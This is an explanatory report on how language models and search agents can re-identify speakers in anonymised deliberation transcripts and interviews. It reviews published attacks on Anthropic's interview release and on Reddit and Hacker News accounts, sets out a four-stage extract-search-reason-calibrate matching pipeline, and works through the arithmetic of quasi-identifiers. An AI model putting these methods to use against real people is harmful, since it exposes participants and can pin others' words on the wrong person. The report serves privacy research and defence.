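# Re-identifying people from civic deliberation transcripts with language models

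## What deliberation transcripts reveal about a speaker

Public bodies often ask residents to discuss a policy question before officials decide it. In a citizens' assembly, dozens of people chosen by lottery spend several days learning about a subject, debating it and voting on recommendations. In a consultation, which is less structured, a government department publishes questions and anyone may write in. Both produce deliberation transcripts, which are written records of what participants said in an organised public discussion, whether software transcribed their speech or they typed it themselves. Organisers usually remove names before sharing the transcripts.

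Re-identification means linking a record without names back to the person it came from. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write, have made this much easier. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed this with published interviews of scientists. Organisers of deliberations now use the same kind of model to sort and summarise what people said.

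### Turns, labels and stories

A transcript is divided into turns, each consisting of what one person says before someone else speaks. Each turn is labelled with a name, a role or a number that identifies the speaker. In *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) describe a three-day assembly they hosted for nineteen undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Everyone had a personal microphone, and the assembly produced more than 40 hours of audio and 34 transcripts containing 6,300 turns. Some of those turns belong to moderators and invited experts. If the students took two-thirds of them, each student would have averaged about 220 turns.

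When a transcript replaces a speaker's name with a number, all of that speaker's turns still share one label, so a job mentioned on the first morning can be linked to a home town mentioned on the second day and an illness on the third. The MIT team's analysis depends on this. The team first used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to extract 488 suggestions from the transcripts, and compared these with the final recommendations to see which ideas had been dropped. They then built "delegate profiles". For a given student and proposal, the model collects every turn across the three days in which the student reveals a position, and the researchers compare these turns with the student's votes. In one case they could trace a changed vote to a conversation with an expert on the last day.

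Deliberation transcripts can help explain why an assembly dropped a proposal. They also collect details about each unnamed speaker, and one correct guess at a speaker's identity would link all of those details to a name. The team's ethics protocol therefore bars release of the full transcripts, and each student agreed to the quotations that appear in the paper.

Much of the re-identification risk comes from the personal stories speakers tell. Participants in a deliberation are expected to give each other reasons, and people often reason from their own experience. Wong (2025), in the MIT thesis *Delibrary*, used a model to tag who had talked about each eventual recommendation, when and where they did so, and whether they drew on personal experience or outside expertise. A speaker's account of how housing support failed their family is more identifying than an opinion about housing support,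 which thousands of people could share, because the account can be checked against outside information.

Typed deliberation usually reveals less about participants. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) describes Polis, a platform where participants submit statements of at most 140 characters and vote on the statements of others. Nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in one such exercise, according to Jigsaw, the Google unit whose software sorted the results. Statements this short leave little room for biographical detail, but the votes can reveal more, because Polis has to keep each person's votes together to group people who vote alike.

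### From the microphone to publication

*Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner et al., 2025) lists 36 tasks in online discussion that machine learning could take on, and 23 tools that already do some of them. The four steps that matter most here are speech recognition, sorting by theme, summary and publication. An assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, went through all four in some form. In autumn 2024, 30 of the county's about 198,000 residents met over two weekends to discuss youth homelessness. The plenary sessions were live-streamed. Most of the detailed work took place in groups of four to six with a facilitator, and the organisers recorded those too. *CCC and DemNext take the first step* (MIT Center for Constructive Communication, 2024) describes the small-group recordings as a first.

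Speech recognition turns the sound into words, and diarisation works out who spoke when. Diarisation software compares voices, so it labels people "speaker 3" rather than by name. It can run locally, without sending anyone's voice elsewhere. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a free package that runs on a single consumer-grade graphics card. In *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026), a cloud service assigned the right speaker to 91.7% of utterances, but the researchers checked only 60 by hand and did no such check on their local software. An error rate of one in twelve would put other people's stories into a participant's file, which could mislead an attacker and lead to the wrong person being named.

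*Thanks for giving me hope* (2024), an account on a German website about citizens' assemblies, says that in Deschutes only two research groups may hold the raw transcripts and voice recordings at this stage, one at MIT and one at Oregon State University's Cascades campus. The Rockefeller Foundation, which helped fund the project, says the recording used a platform from Cortico, a non-profit.

At the second weekend, delegates read AI-generated summaries of what their own group and the other groups had discussed two weeks before. DemocracyNext, one of the organisers, described the recordings on democracy.community as "fully anonymized" so that people could speak freely, but the MIT Center for Constructive Communication was still anonymising them in December. So a model had processed the small-group conversations, and delegates had read summaries of other groups' discussions, before the anonymisation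 was complete.

Wong later sorted the text by theme, tagging it with GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI does not release this model for others to run, so the text must have passed through the servers of OpenAI or a cloud partner. A contract can forbid those companies from keeping or reading the text, but its raw form still passes through the machines of more organisations than the two research groups that may hold it.

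The fullest account for typed responses is *Consult* (2025), a public record in which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes its sorting tool. A model labels each answer as for or against the proposal, draws up themes from batches of answers, merges duplicate themes, and then assigns themes to every answer and gives a reason. DSIT runs the model (GPT-4o) inside a government cloud account and states that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can see the responses. Civil servants on the consultation and cleared staff on the tool's team can see them. An outside company may also hold the text, because DSIT sometimes hosts consultations on a commercial survey site, according to its privacy notice of October 2025. DSIT's page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the tool was in use on a small number of live consultations in September 2026,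 with wider release planned for 2027. Officials took a median of 23 seconds to review the themes for a response.

In the *Consult* record, DSIT says that it does not change the free-text answers and that the past consultations it tested on contain no personal data. These statements seem to conflict, but they could both be true if other departments had cleaned the answers before sharing them, or if "personal data" means only the name and contact fields. In the second case, respondents' stories would still be in the answers. By comparison, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes how researchers went through 200 quotations from two civic conversation projects by hand and removed personal details before any model processed them.

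Summaries normally reveal the least about a speaker. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions, had 18 models summarise them, and found that the summaries under-represented minority views. This is a fault in a democratic tool, though it probably also hides some unusual speakers. That protection is accidental, and no organiser could promise it to a participant.

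Projects differ most in what they publish. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose principles many assemblies follow, says that small-group discussions should stay private. Some projects publish more. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes the Fora collection of public conversations as "lightly anonymized", meaning that the speakers' names were removed. People Powered's *Using AI during a participatory process, part 2* recommends tools that link a finding to the exact moment in a recording, which restores the voice that a transcript leaves out. It also recommends tools that let people approve the transcript of their own speech. Democracy Technologies reported on a French project to feed an assembly's content, including its debates, to a model that any citizen can question.

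### How a few details single someone out

Removing names deals with direct identifiers, the details that name a person outright, such as a name, an address or a telephone number. Quasi-identifiers are harder. A quasi-identifier, such as a job, a town or a date, identifies no one alone but can do so in combination. The classic figure comes from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans; Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, cite it at the head of a long line of such results. The people who could still be the speaker, given everything an attacker knows, form the anonymity set. (Data-protection law has its own test of when data are anonymous.)

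In an invented example, someone from a town of 20,000 tells an assembly on emergency housing that they work as a paramedic and lost a home to fire the year before. If one resident in 500 is a paramedic, the speaker's occupation narrows the anonymity set from 20,000 people to 40. If one resident in 1,000 lost a home to fire that year, and this is independent of occupation, the chance that none of the other 39 paramedics did is 0.999 to the power of 39, or about 96%. The second fact therefore very probably narrows the set to one.

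The speaker can be singled out mainly because the event is rare. If the speaker had instead mentioned something that happens to one resident in 40, we should expect about one of the other 39 paramedics to fit the description too, and the speaker would be the only match just 37% of the time. The product 20,000 × 1/500 × 1/40 equals one, but that is the expected number of matches before we know that the speaker is one of them.

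Real details are also rarely independent. People in one trade often share ages, neighbourhoods and experiences, so multiplying the frequencies of these details tends to underestimate how many people match them all. Even if only one person matches, the attacker still needs another source that connects the fire to a named person, such as a local news story, a fundraising page or a neighbour's memory.

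### Who is looking

One bit of information is enough to halve the number of candidates, so picking one person out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. For a town of 20,000, that is 14.3 bits. In the example, the job provides about 9 bits and the fire about 10, which together exceed 14.3, so the speaker is very probably the only resident who matches both. The number of bits an attacker needs depends on how many candidates the attacker starts with.

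| Attacker's starting knowledge | Candidates | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| The country only | 60,000,000 | 25.8 |
| The town | 20,000 | 14.3 |
| The list of a 100-member assembly | 100 | 6.6 |
| The list of a 29-member assembly | 29 | 4.9 |
| Who sat in a small group of five | 5 | 2.3 |

Someone with the list of 100 members can usually identify the speaker from the job alone, without the detail about the fire. If one person in 500 is a paramedic, the chance that none of the other 99 members is one is about 82%.

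Such lists are easy to find. The OECD's principles allow organisers to publicise participants' identities after the process ends, if the participants consent. Two Deschutes members discussed the experience under their own names and occupations on OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2025), a public radio programme. Each member who goes public shortens the list of possible identities for those who do not. Organisers also publish figures to show that the lottery produced a fair cross-section. The *2024 Deschutes Civic Assembly Demographic Profile* (2024) breaks down the 29 people present on the first day by seven characteristics, and six of its categories contain only one person. A passing remark that places the speaker in one of those six categories reduces the anonymity set from 29 to one. The profile doesn't name anyone, but anyone who was in the room may be able to name that person.

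Fellow participants, neighbours and employers know things about a speaker that no web page records. They may also start with a name and look for that person's turns in the transcript, as an employer might after giving someone time off to take part. Deleting details that a stranger could search for may do little to stop these readers.

### Three routes, and how researchers score them

An attacker can use style, context or memorisation. Style means habits of language, such as favourite fillers, sentence length and ways of hedging. Stylometry measures these habits to tell authors or speakers apart. Speaker attribution is the task of deciding from a transcript's words alone who is speaking, or whether two transcripts share a speaker. This could matter for Deschutes, where live-streamed plenaries and radio interviews provide samples of members' speech to compare with an unnamed small-group transcript.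 Context means the details a speaker mentions, as with the paramedic. A search agent, a language model that runs web searches and reasons over the results, can look up these details with little human effort. Memorisation is a model's retention of particular text or facts from its training, which may let it identify a person without searching.

Attacks also differ in what they produce. Naming identifies a person. Linking establishes that two records come from the same person, who may remain unnamed. Attribute inference guesses a fact about a person, such as an age band or occupation, and may neither name them nor link their records. The results of one attack can be used in another. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) describes an experiment in which software guessed speakers' attributes from voice recordings, then used the guesses to match recordings. Matching worked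 better against a guessed profile than against the speaker's true attributes, apparently because the software made the same mistakes both times, so even a wrong guess can help link a person's records.

Attacks that name speakers are usually scored on precision, the share of named people who are named correctly, and recall, the share of all targets who are named correctly. An attacker who targets 100 speakers, names 20 and gets 15 right has a precision of 75% and a recall of 15%. An attack with low recall is still serious for the few people it identifies if the names it gives are nearly always right.

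Linking experiments more often report AUC or equal error rate. AUC is the probability that a true match scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Chance is 50%, and a lower rate is better for the attacker. Both figures are hard to interpret without the size of the candidate list. With an AUC of 0.9, an average of about ten wrong people will outrank the right one on a list of 100, and about 2,000 will in a town of 20,000.

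Average risk scores can also hide differences between speakers. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) scored nearly 5,000 speakers individually after software had disguised their voices. Most speakers were either easy or hard to link, with few in between, and which speakers were easy to link depended on the disguise and the attack. This pattern should not be assumed to hold for transcripts, but if it did, an organiser could not identify the vulnerable participants in advance.

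### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published re-identification attack on a real deliberation corpus. Wen and Li's review of earlier work covers interviews, online posts, film ratings and location traces, but no assemblies or consultations. The closest work may be *Point of Order* (2025), which trained models on about 1.7 million words of labelled transcripts to imitate individual speakers at an appeals court, a school board and a district council. That is a different task from identifying an unknown speaker, because the speaker labels were part of the input.

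The gap is weak evidence of safety, because outsiders have had so little data to attack. Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no datasets of deliberative assemblies existed, so they ran their own assembly, but they withheld the transcripts. Most of the experimental evidence therefore comes from interviews, telephone calls and online posts, and it does not transfer directly to assemblies. Someone interviewed alone about their work will probably give more searchable detail per hour than a member of a five-person group discussing homelessness. But the assembly member talks for days under one label, and an attacker may have only 29 people to consider instead of 60 million.

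## Re-identification of real published interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about AI and work, without the interviewees' names. Several research groups have since tried to identify them. Their results are the closest thing to a field test of what a stranger can learn from a published transcript.

### What Anthropic told the interviewees

A program built on Anthropic's model Claude asked the questions, and the interviewees typed their answers over 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic (2025) recruited them through crowdworker platforms, which pay people for small online tasks, and took only those whose main job was not crowdwork. A thousand had a general range of occupations, with teaching and computing the largest groups. Another 125 were scientists, and 125 worked in creative fields, almost half of them as writers.

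According to Anthropic, every participant gave informed consent to the public release of the transcripts. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, by Northeastern University computer scientist Tianshi Li, quotes the interview script for the general workforce, which included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Strictly, this promised only that Anthropic wouldn't attribute the answers to anyone, and the company kept that promise. But participants could easily have taken it to mean that readers wouldn't be able to identify them either.

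Anthropic also deleted some details before release. Li wrote to the company a day after the interviews came out and enclosed a few of her matches. She asked it to take down or hide the dataset, tell participants about the risk and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the deletions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company then clarified in the dataset's description that consent covered the raw transcripts. It had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. A company spokesperson added in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

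Anthropic's position holds only if participants could tell which details would identify them. That was hard for the scientists, because their interviews opened with a request to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output. Scientists would find it difficult to answer without describing something a search engine can find, and the follow-up questions drew out more. Li told Northeastern University that people disclose things gradually in such interviews and "may not fully realize what they have shared". For sessions completed after 23 March 2026, whether Anthropic publishes de-identified responses depends on choices participants make during the session.

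### From a project to its authors

The attacks on the scientists match a scientist's account of a project to a publicly available work, and then the work to its authors. In an invented example, a scientist describes three summers spent measuring whether road salt changes the calls of pond frogs, with two colleagues and a disappointing result. Software that deletes names, places and dates would leave this account almost unchanged. But few people have studied the question, so a search agent can go through the papers on it, discard those with the wrong method or too many authors, and return the one that fits.

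That paper reveals whatever the redaction removed, such as the name of the university, and narrows the possible interviewees to three people, or to one if the matching work is a doctoral thesis.

A specialist in frogs could always have done this, but according to Li it now takes less effort. Each attempt took about four minutes, cost less than half a dollar and required no knowledge of the field. Language models can also match text by meaning. The matches Li accepted were based partly on shared jargon and partly on descriptions in ordinary language, which a keyword search would probably have missed because they did not repeat the paper's wording.

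Li first had a model sort the 125 scientists' interviews, and it found 24 that mentioned at least one published work. A search agent then looked for each work, rated its confidence in each candidate on a five-step scale, and gave reasons for and against it. Seven interviews had a candidate with the top rating. Li compared these interviews with the publications by hand, checking methods, results, timelines and team make-up, and accepted six of the matches.

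In the seventh case, the project seemed to still be under review, but the agent had found similar earlier papers by many of the same authors. Li did not count this case but thinks re-identification is likely once the paper is published. An organiser who releases a transcript faces the same problem, because the public record keeps growing after the release.

Li linked six interviews to specific works. Some of the works were theses or dissertations, which have one author and so point to one person, but Li does not say how many. The others have co-authors, and further details in the interview may or may not show which of them was speaking. The attack therefore singled out at most six people.

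### Nine of 33, or nine of 125

In February 2026, a second team tried to re-identify the same scientists. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a model condense each transcript into a profile of the speaker, then had a search agent look for that person. They tested this on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They rejected the other two because the transcript contradicted the academic's public profile.

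The paper reports its nine identifications both as 27% of the 33 scientists who describe past research and as 7% of all 125 scientists in the release. It puts "at least" before the second figure, and the authors did not attack the other 92 interviews. Li's attack succeeded on 25% of the interviews she tried, or about 5% of all the scientists. Quoting 27% as the risk to a scientist who took part overstates the measured figure almost fourfold.

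Nine of the agent's 11 names were correct, a precision of 82%, but with so few names the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 98%. The other 22 attempts ended in refusals or abstentions, which the paper counts together. Only an abstention is evidence that the transcript gave the agent too little information, because a refusal reflects the model's safety training and another model might not refuse.

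Lermen and colleagues report 50% more matches than Li. They also tried to identify the speakers in more interviews, so the two success rates are nearly the same. They concede that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either experiment.

### All 1,250 transcripts

Scientists made up only a tenth of the release. In October 2026, Wen and Li (again Tianshi Li) reported running a search agent on all of it, including the 1,000 interviews with the general workforce. On the first run, the agent returned a high-confidence candidate for 124 transcripts, or 9.9%. In 60 of these cases it had found Anthropic's own dataset on the web, and in three it had found a business, which left 61 transcripts with a named individual.

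A search agent words its queries differently each time, so it may match someone with a common professional profile to a different stranger on every run. Wen and Li therefore repeated the search up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. They also re-ran the 60 cases that had led back to the dataset, and 11 of these now produced a person. They added one more transcript from a second version of the attack, which looked for matching public works. Of the resulting 73 transcripts, 43 passed, or 3.4% of the release.

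At least 19 of the 61 people named on the first run did not pass. Some of those names may still have been correct, but an attacker who stopped after one run would not have known which.

Three of the 43 matches were creatives, which leaves 40 among the scientists and the general workforce. Wen and Li found a higher rate among the scientists, so at most 35 of the 1,000 workers were matched, or 3.5%. The workers are the group closest to ordinary residents, and some of them were matched through professional and business pages instead of academic ones.

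In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) also ran the attack on all 1,250 interviews, to find real transcripts for testing defences, and arrived at 53. This differs from Wen and Li's 43 probably because the two papers used different counting rules. Li, Wen and Li kept a transcript if the evidence led to a specific person or a small set of people, such as a paper's co-authors. Wen and Li required the agent to identify the same individual in three runs out of four. An interview that leads to a paper with four authors can therefore be counted in the 53 but not the 43 if the agent picks a different author each time.

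| Source | Interviews attacked | Matches accepted | Share of those attacked | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* | 24 scientists | 6 | 25% | A specific published work |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9 | 27% | A named person whom the researchers judged correct |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | The same person in at least three of four runs |
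| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% | A specific person or a small set of people |

### Checking a match without the answer

No interviewee has confirmed any of these matches. Instead, the researchers checked them by comparing the transcript with the candidate's public record and by repeating the search.

Checking a match by reading is convincing when many unusual details agree, as they did in Li's six cases. It is weaker when the details are ordinary, because a reader who already has a name in mind tends to notice what fits. Getting the same result repeatedly shows that it is stable but not that it is correct, because the same model with the same search tools can make the same mistake four times. Wen and Li say that their matches remain uncertain.

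Asking the people identified would show whether the matches are correct, but a message to the wrong person would tell an outsider about somebody else's interview. Wen and Li withhold the identifying information partly because it could implicate people who had nothing to do with the interviews.

Without the true identities, nobody can count how many of the 1,250 people the attack missed either. The 3.4% figure could be too high if some matches are wrong, or too low if a better attack would have found more people. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with another dataset in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, and reported only the number of links they could corroborate, with no success rate. Wen and Li then built 822 synthetic interviews around people whose identities they knew.

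The agreement between the studies is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it seems, because Tianshi Li worked on three of the four. Lermen's separate team, which included a researcher from Anthropic, found a similar rate for the scientists, but it followed Li's precedent of having a person judge the matches.

Scientists are also unusually easy to look up because they publish under their own names, in searchable databases, and in much the same vocabulary they use with an interviewer. This cannot fully explain the result, since writers also publish under their names and only three of the 125 creatives were among the 43. The questions probably made a difference too. Anthropic asked the scientists to describe one project from beginning to end, whereas its stated aim with the creatives was to learn how AI fitted into their creative process.

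### What carries over to an assembly

Most residents at a citizens' assembly have no publications to match, but an attacker can use other records. Ko and colleagues gave a search agent 40 search histories from the logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006, and corroborated the identities of ten people. Some were identified through a professional licence or a business website, and others through a competition entry or the combination of a job, a local institution and a distinctive habit. The rate of ten in 40 can't be applied to the general public, because the researchers chose histories that had more than 200 queries each and kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. Still, the result shows that the method works on people who have never written a scientific paper.

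Assembly members may also reveal details about themselves in much the same way as interviewees do. In the Anthropic interviews, the agent's queries often drew on the first exchange, in which people described their background. Small groups at an assembly often start with introductions too, and a good facilitator asks follow-up questions, as the AI interviewer did. An organiser could cut the introductions from a shared transcript with little effect on the analysis, although members may repeat those facts later.

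There is no good reason to apply these percentages, including the 3.4% rate, to an assembly. Residents leave fewer searchable traces than scientists, but they talk for much longer, and the researchers who tried to identify the interviewees had no list of participants to narrow the search. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences.

The consequences of a correct match are easier to compare. Li found that some scientists doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid. Anthropic reported that 69% of interviewees from the general workforce mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. Members of an assembly on AI might well say similar things, and the colleagues they criticise could live in the same town.

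A wrong match can do as much damage as a correct one, but to someone who never said the words. In Wen and Li's synthetic interviews, the agent sometimes had the right name in its search results but failed to choose it, and in 81.6% of those cases it named another specific person. At an assembly, the wrong person could be another member or a neighbour with the same job, who would then have someone else's illness or opinions attached to their name. They would struggle to disprove the match unless the real speaker came forward. The organiser could deny it, but people would then take the organiser's silence about any later guess as confirmation.

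## Experiments in which the true identities are known

Nobody has confirmed the matches in Anthropic's interviews, but in other experiments the researchers already know who the people are. They hide the names, run the attack and check its answers, which lets them measure precision and recall. However, people whose identities are easy to establish may also be unusually easy to find.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran what they call the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. They concluded that models could do this on an unprecedented scale, and that anonymising the text did not prevent it. The later experiments go further, identifying people by name or at least linking two records of the same person.

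### How researchers build an answer key

Lermen and colleagues collected accounts on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, whose owners had identified themselves by posting a link to their own LinkedIn page. A model then deleted names (except those of colleagues), web addresses and account handles from the posts, but left employers, universities and interests. The attack had to recover the deleted LinkedIn link.

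Researchers can also split one person's posts into two sets and test whether an attack links them. This works for any active account, including accounts whose owners have never revealed their names. However, the two sets probably resemble each other more than two accounts that one person deliberately keeps separate.

Wen and Li instead had a model write fictional interviews using facts that real people had published about themselves.

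### Matching accounts across platforms

In the first test by Lermen and colleagues, a search agent received a summary of each person's cleaned-up posts and looked for that person on the web. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, a recall of 67%. It named 25 incorrectly, for a precision of 90%, and abstained on 86, though these reported counts add up to 337 rather than 338. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

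The agent did less well on Reddit. It named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for feedback on their CVs, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Many of these people had written only general remarks about software jobs, so the agent had little to search for once the direct identifiers were removed.

A test on the open web can't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. The team therefore built a second attack that matches two fixed collections of profiles in four stages:

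1. **Extract.** A model reads a person's posts and lists revealing features, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. **Search.** Software turns each list into an embedding, a string of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieves the nearest candidates.
3. **Reason.** A model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate or none. In the LinkedIn test the shortlist had 100 people, and a stronger model then checked the choice.
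4. **Calibrate.** The attack ranks its matches by confidence and drops those below a threshold. Raising the threshold increases precision and lowers recall.

In the main test, the researchers used the attack to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. They compared it with an older method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had devised to identify people in film ratings released by Netflix. The researchers adapted that method to describe each person by a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. Two people's similarity is the total weight of the attributes they share, divided by the total weight of the attributes either has. An attribute that *c* people have gets a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), so one that ten people share counts almost four times as much as one that 10,000 share.

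| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute checklist | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search, then reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning stage raises recall at 99% precision tenfold, so it matters most to an attacker who must avoid mistakes. The checklist's failure is weaker evidence against the older method than it seems, because that method was designed for ratings, not conversation. Ko and colleagues tested it on the Netflix ratings, with 1,000 users and only two slightly altered ratings to go on. It found the right person 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 53% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them were right at least 97% of the time. The main advance is therefore that an attacker can now do with ordinary prose what once required structured data.

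Two records are much easier to match when they have more in common. Lermen and colleagues tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in smaller film forums. At 90% precision, the attack correctly matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A member who talks for three days at an assembly could still be hard to match if nothing they say appears anywhere else.

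The attack can link records from different periods. When the researchers split Reddit histories into halves a year apart, it linked about a third of users at 99% precision.

### Larger pools and missing people

Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. These are the figures for matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 90% precision:

| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Search alone |
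|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |

For the full attack, the researchers fitted the line recall = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*, where *N* is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in candidates lowers recall by about nine percentage points. They extend the line to 100 million candidates, where recall would be 27%, but they measured nothing beyond 89,000.

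Recall rises as the pool of candidates shrinks, so an attacker with an assembly's member list would have an advantage. Cutting the pool from 89,000 to 100 raises recall from 55% to 82%. The gain is substantial, but smaller than one might expect from a list almost 900 times shorter, presumably because many of the failures involve people whose two records have little in common, and a shorter list does not add anything to compare.

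In all of these tests, everyone had a matching account somewhere in the pool. A real attacker can't assume this, least of all with an assembly chosen by lottery, where some members may never have posted anything. Suppose that a share π of the targets have a match. The attack names the right person for a share *T* of them and a wrong person for a share *W*. For people with no match, it still names somebody in a share *F* of cases. Then:

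precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

A hypothetical attack with *T* at 60% and both *W* and *F* at 5% has a precision of 92% if everyone has a match. If only one person in ten has a match, the same attack has a precision of 55%.

Lermen and colleagues report that their attack would keep a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This result is fragile because it depends on a threshold at which they happened to see no false matches among the about 5,000 people they tested who had no match. By the formula, a single false match among them would have cut precision to about 4%.

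### Synthetic interviews about real people

The 822 subjects of Wen and Li's AgentDoxx come from a Reddit forum where people say who they are and take questions from strangers. The researchers collected web pages that these people had linked to, and a model extracted facts from the pages. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work, based on eight questions drawn from Anthropic's workforce interviews. It was told to include as many of the facts as sounded natural and to describe direct identifiers instead of stating them. Reviewers checked the interviews that two other models had flagged, and all personal names were removed before the attacks.

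Of the extracted facts, 31% were stated outright in the interviews and another 22% were conveyed indirectly. Nearly half of these appeared in the first answer. If real transcripts follow the same pattern, cutting the introductions would still leave about half of the revealing facts.

Thirty people tried to tell the synthetic interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The test didn't measure how much the interviews reveal about their subjects. They probably reveal more than real ones do, since the model worked from a list of searchable facts and every subject had a public web page.

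The researchers tested 15 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for reasoning or search, and removed results from the original Reddit forum. The five best configurations named 47.0% to 48.3% of the subjects. These rates aren't comparable to the 3.4% that the researchers accepted in Anthropic's real interviews, both because of how the subjects were chosen and because a configuration could propose several names for one interview and succeed if any of them was right.

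Such a list of guesses would be much less useful to an attacker than a single reliable name. For the six strongest configurations with search, only 18% to 45% of the proposed names were correct. When the researchers kept only the names that the model had labelled with high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. One of the six, the Chinese model Kimi K3, still identified 39% of the subjects under this rule.

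This filter takes no extra work, but it doesn't work for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers labeled "very high" were right 97% of the time, but those labeled "high" were right only 44% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know the true identities would struggle to tell which labels to trust.

Occupation also made a large difference. Averaged over the configurations, confident answers correctly identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's university, field and publications are all indexed and together match only one person, whereas an actor shares each film credit with a large cast. Journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors and actors make up 57% of the subjects, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how often a paramedic or a retired bus driver would be identified.

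### Search and prior knowledge

Wen and Li ran four of the models with and without web search to separate what the models found online from what they had learned in training. Without search, three open-weight models that anyone can download and run (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) each named between 15% and 28% of the subjects. The older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%.

The researchers also checked when each correct name first appeared. If a model searched for the name before any result had contained it, the model had probably already guessed it and was using the search for confirmation. If the name appeared in the results first, the search had probably supplied it, which counted as discovery. For Kimi K3, confirmation accounted for 22.4% of all interviews and discovery for 19.1%. When the researchers repeated these interviews without search, the model correctly identified 81% of the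 confirmation cases and 25% of the discovery cases, which supports their interpretation. GPT-5.6 Terra at high reasoning effort and both Gemini models relied far more on discovery.

When a subject appeared anywhere in the search results, the models named that person in 91.2% of cases. But even the best configuration got the subject into the results for only 53.3% of the interviews. People who aren't identified are therefore protected mostly because the search doesn't reach a page about them, and this protection could weaken as search tools improve or new pages appear.

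Newer models can recognise many more people without searching. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 15,136 reviews that researchers had written anonymously for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public, but one member of the research team had helped run the conference and held the records. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 read one review at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates, and named the reviewer 55% of the time. It can't have memorised the reviews, so it must have recognised the reviewers from what it had learned about them elsewhere.

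The same model named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The rate was 69% for accounts with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for accounts with none. When the model's stated confidence was 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

This kind of recognition depends on the model's familiarity with the person. The researchers asked the model how familiar it was with each conference reviewer by name, and it identified none of the reviews by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. Similarly, in an earlier test on published quotations, *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models named the author of an isolated quotation about a quarter of the time, and more often when the author was famous.

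Most members of an assembly should be safe from recognition by today's models, because they have published too little. Invited experts, local politicians and prolific online commenters in the same transcript may not be safe, nor may academics and campaigners who answer a public consultation. Before releasing anything, an organiser could ask a model to rate how familiar it is with each participant's name. These ratings predicted fairly well which Reddit accounts a model could identify (AUC 0.89). The check would soon go out of date, though. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

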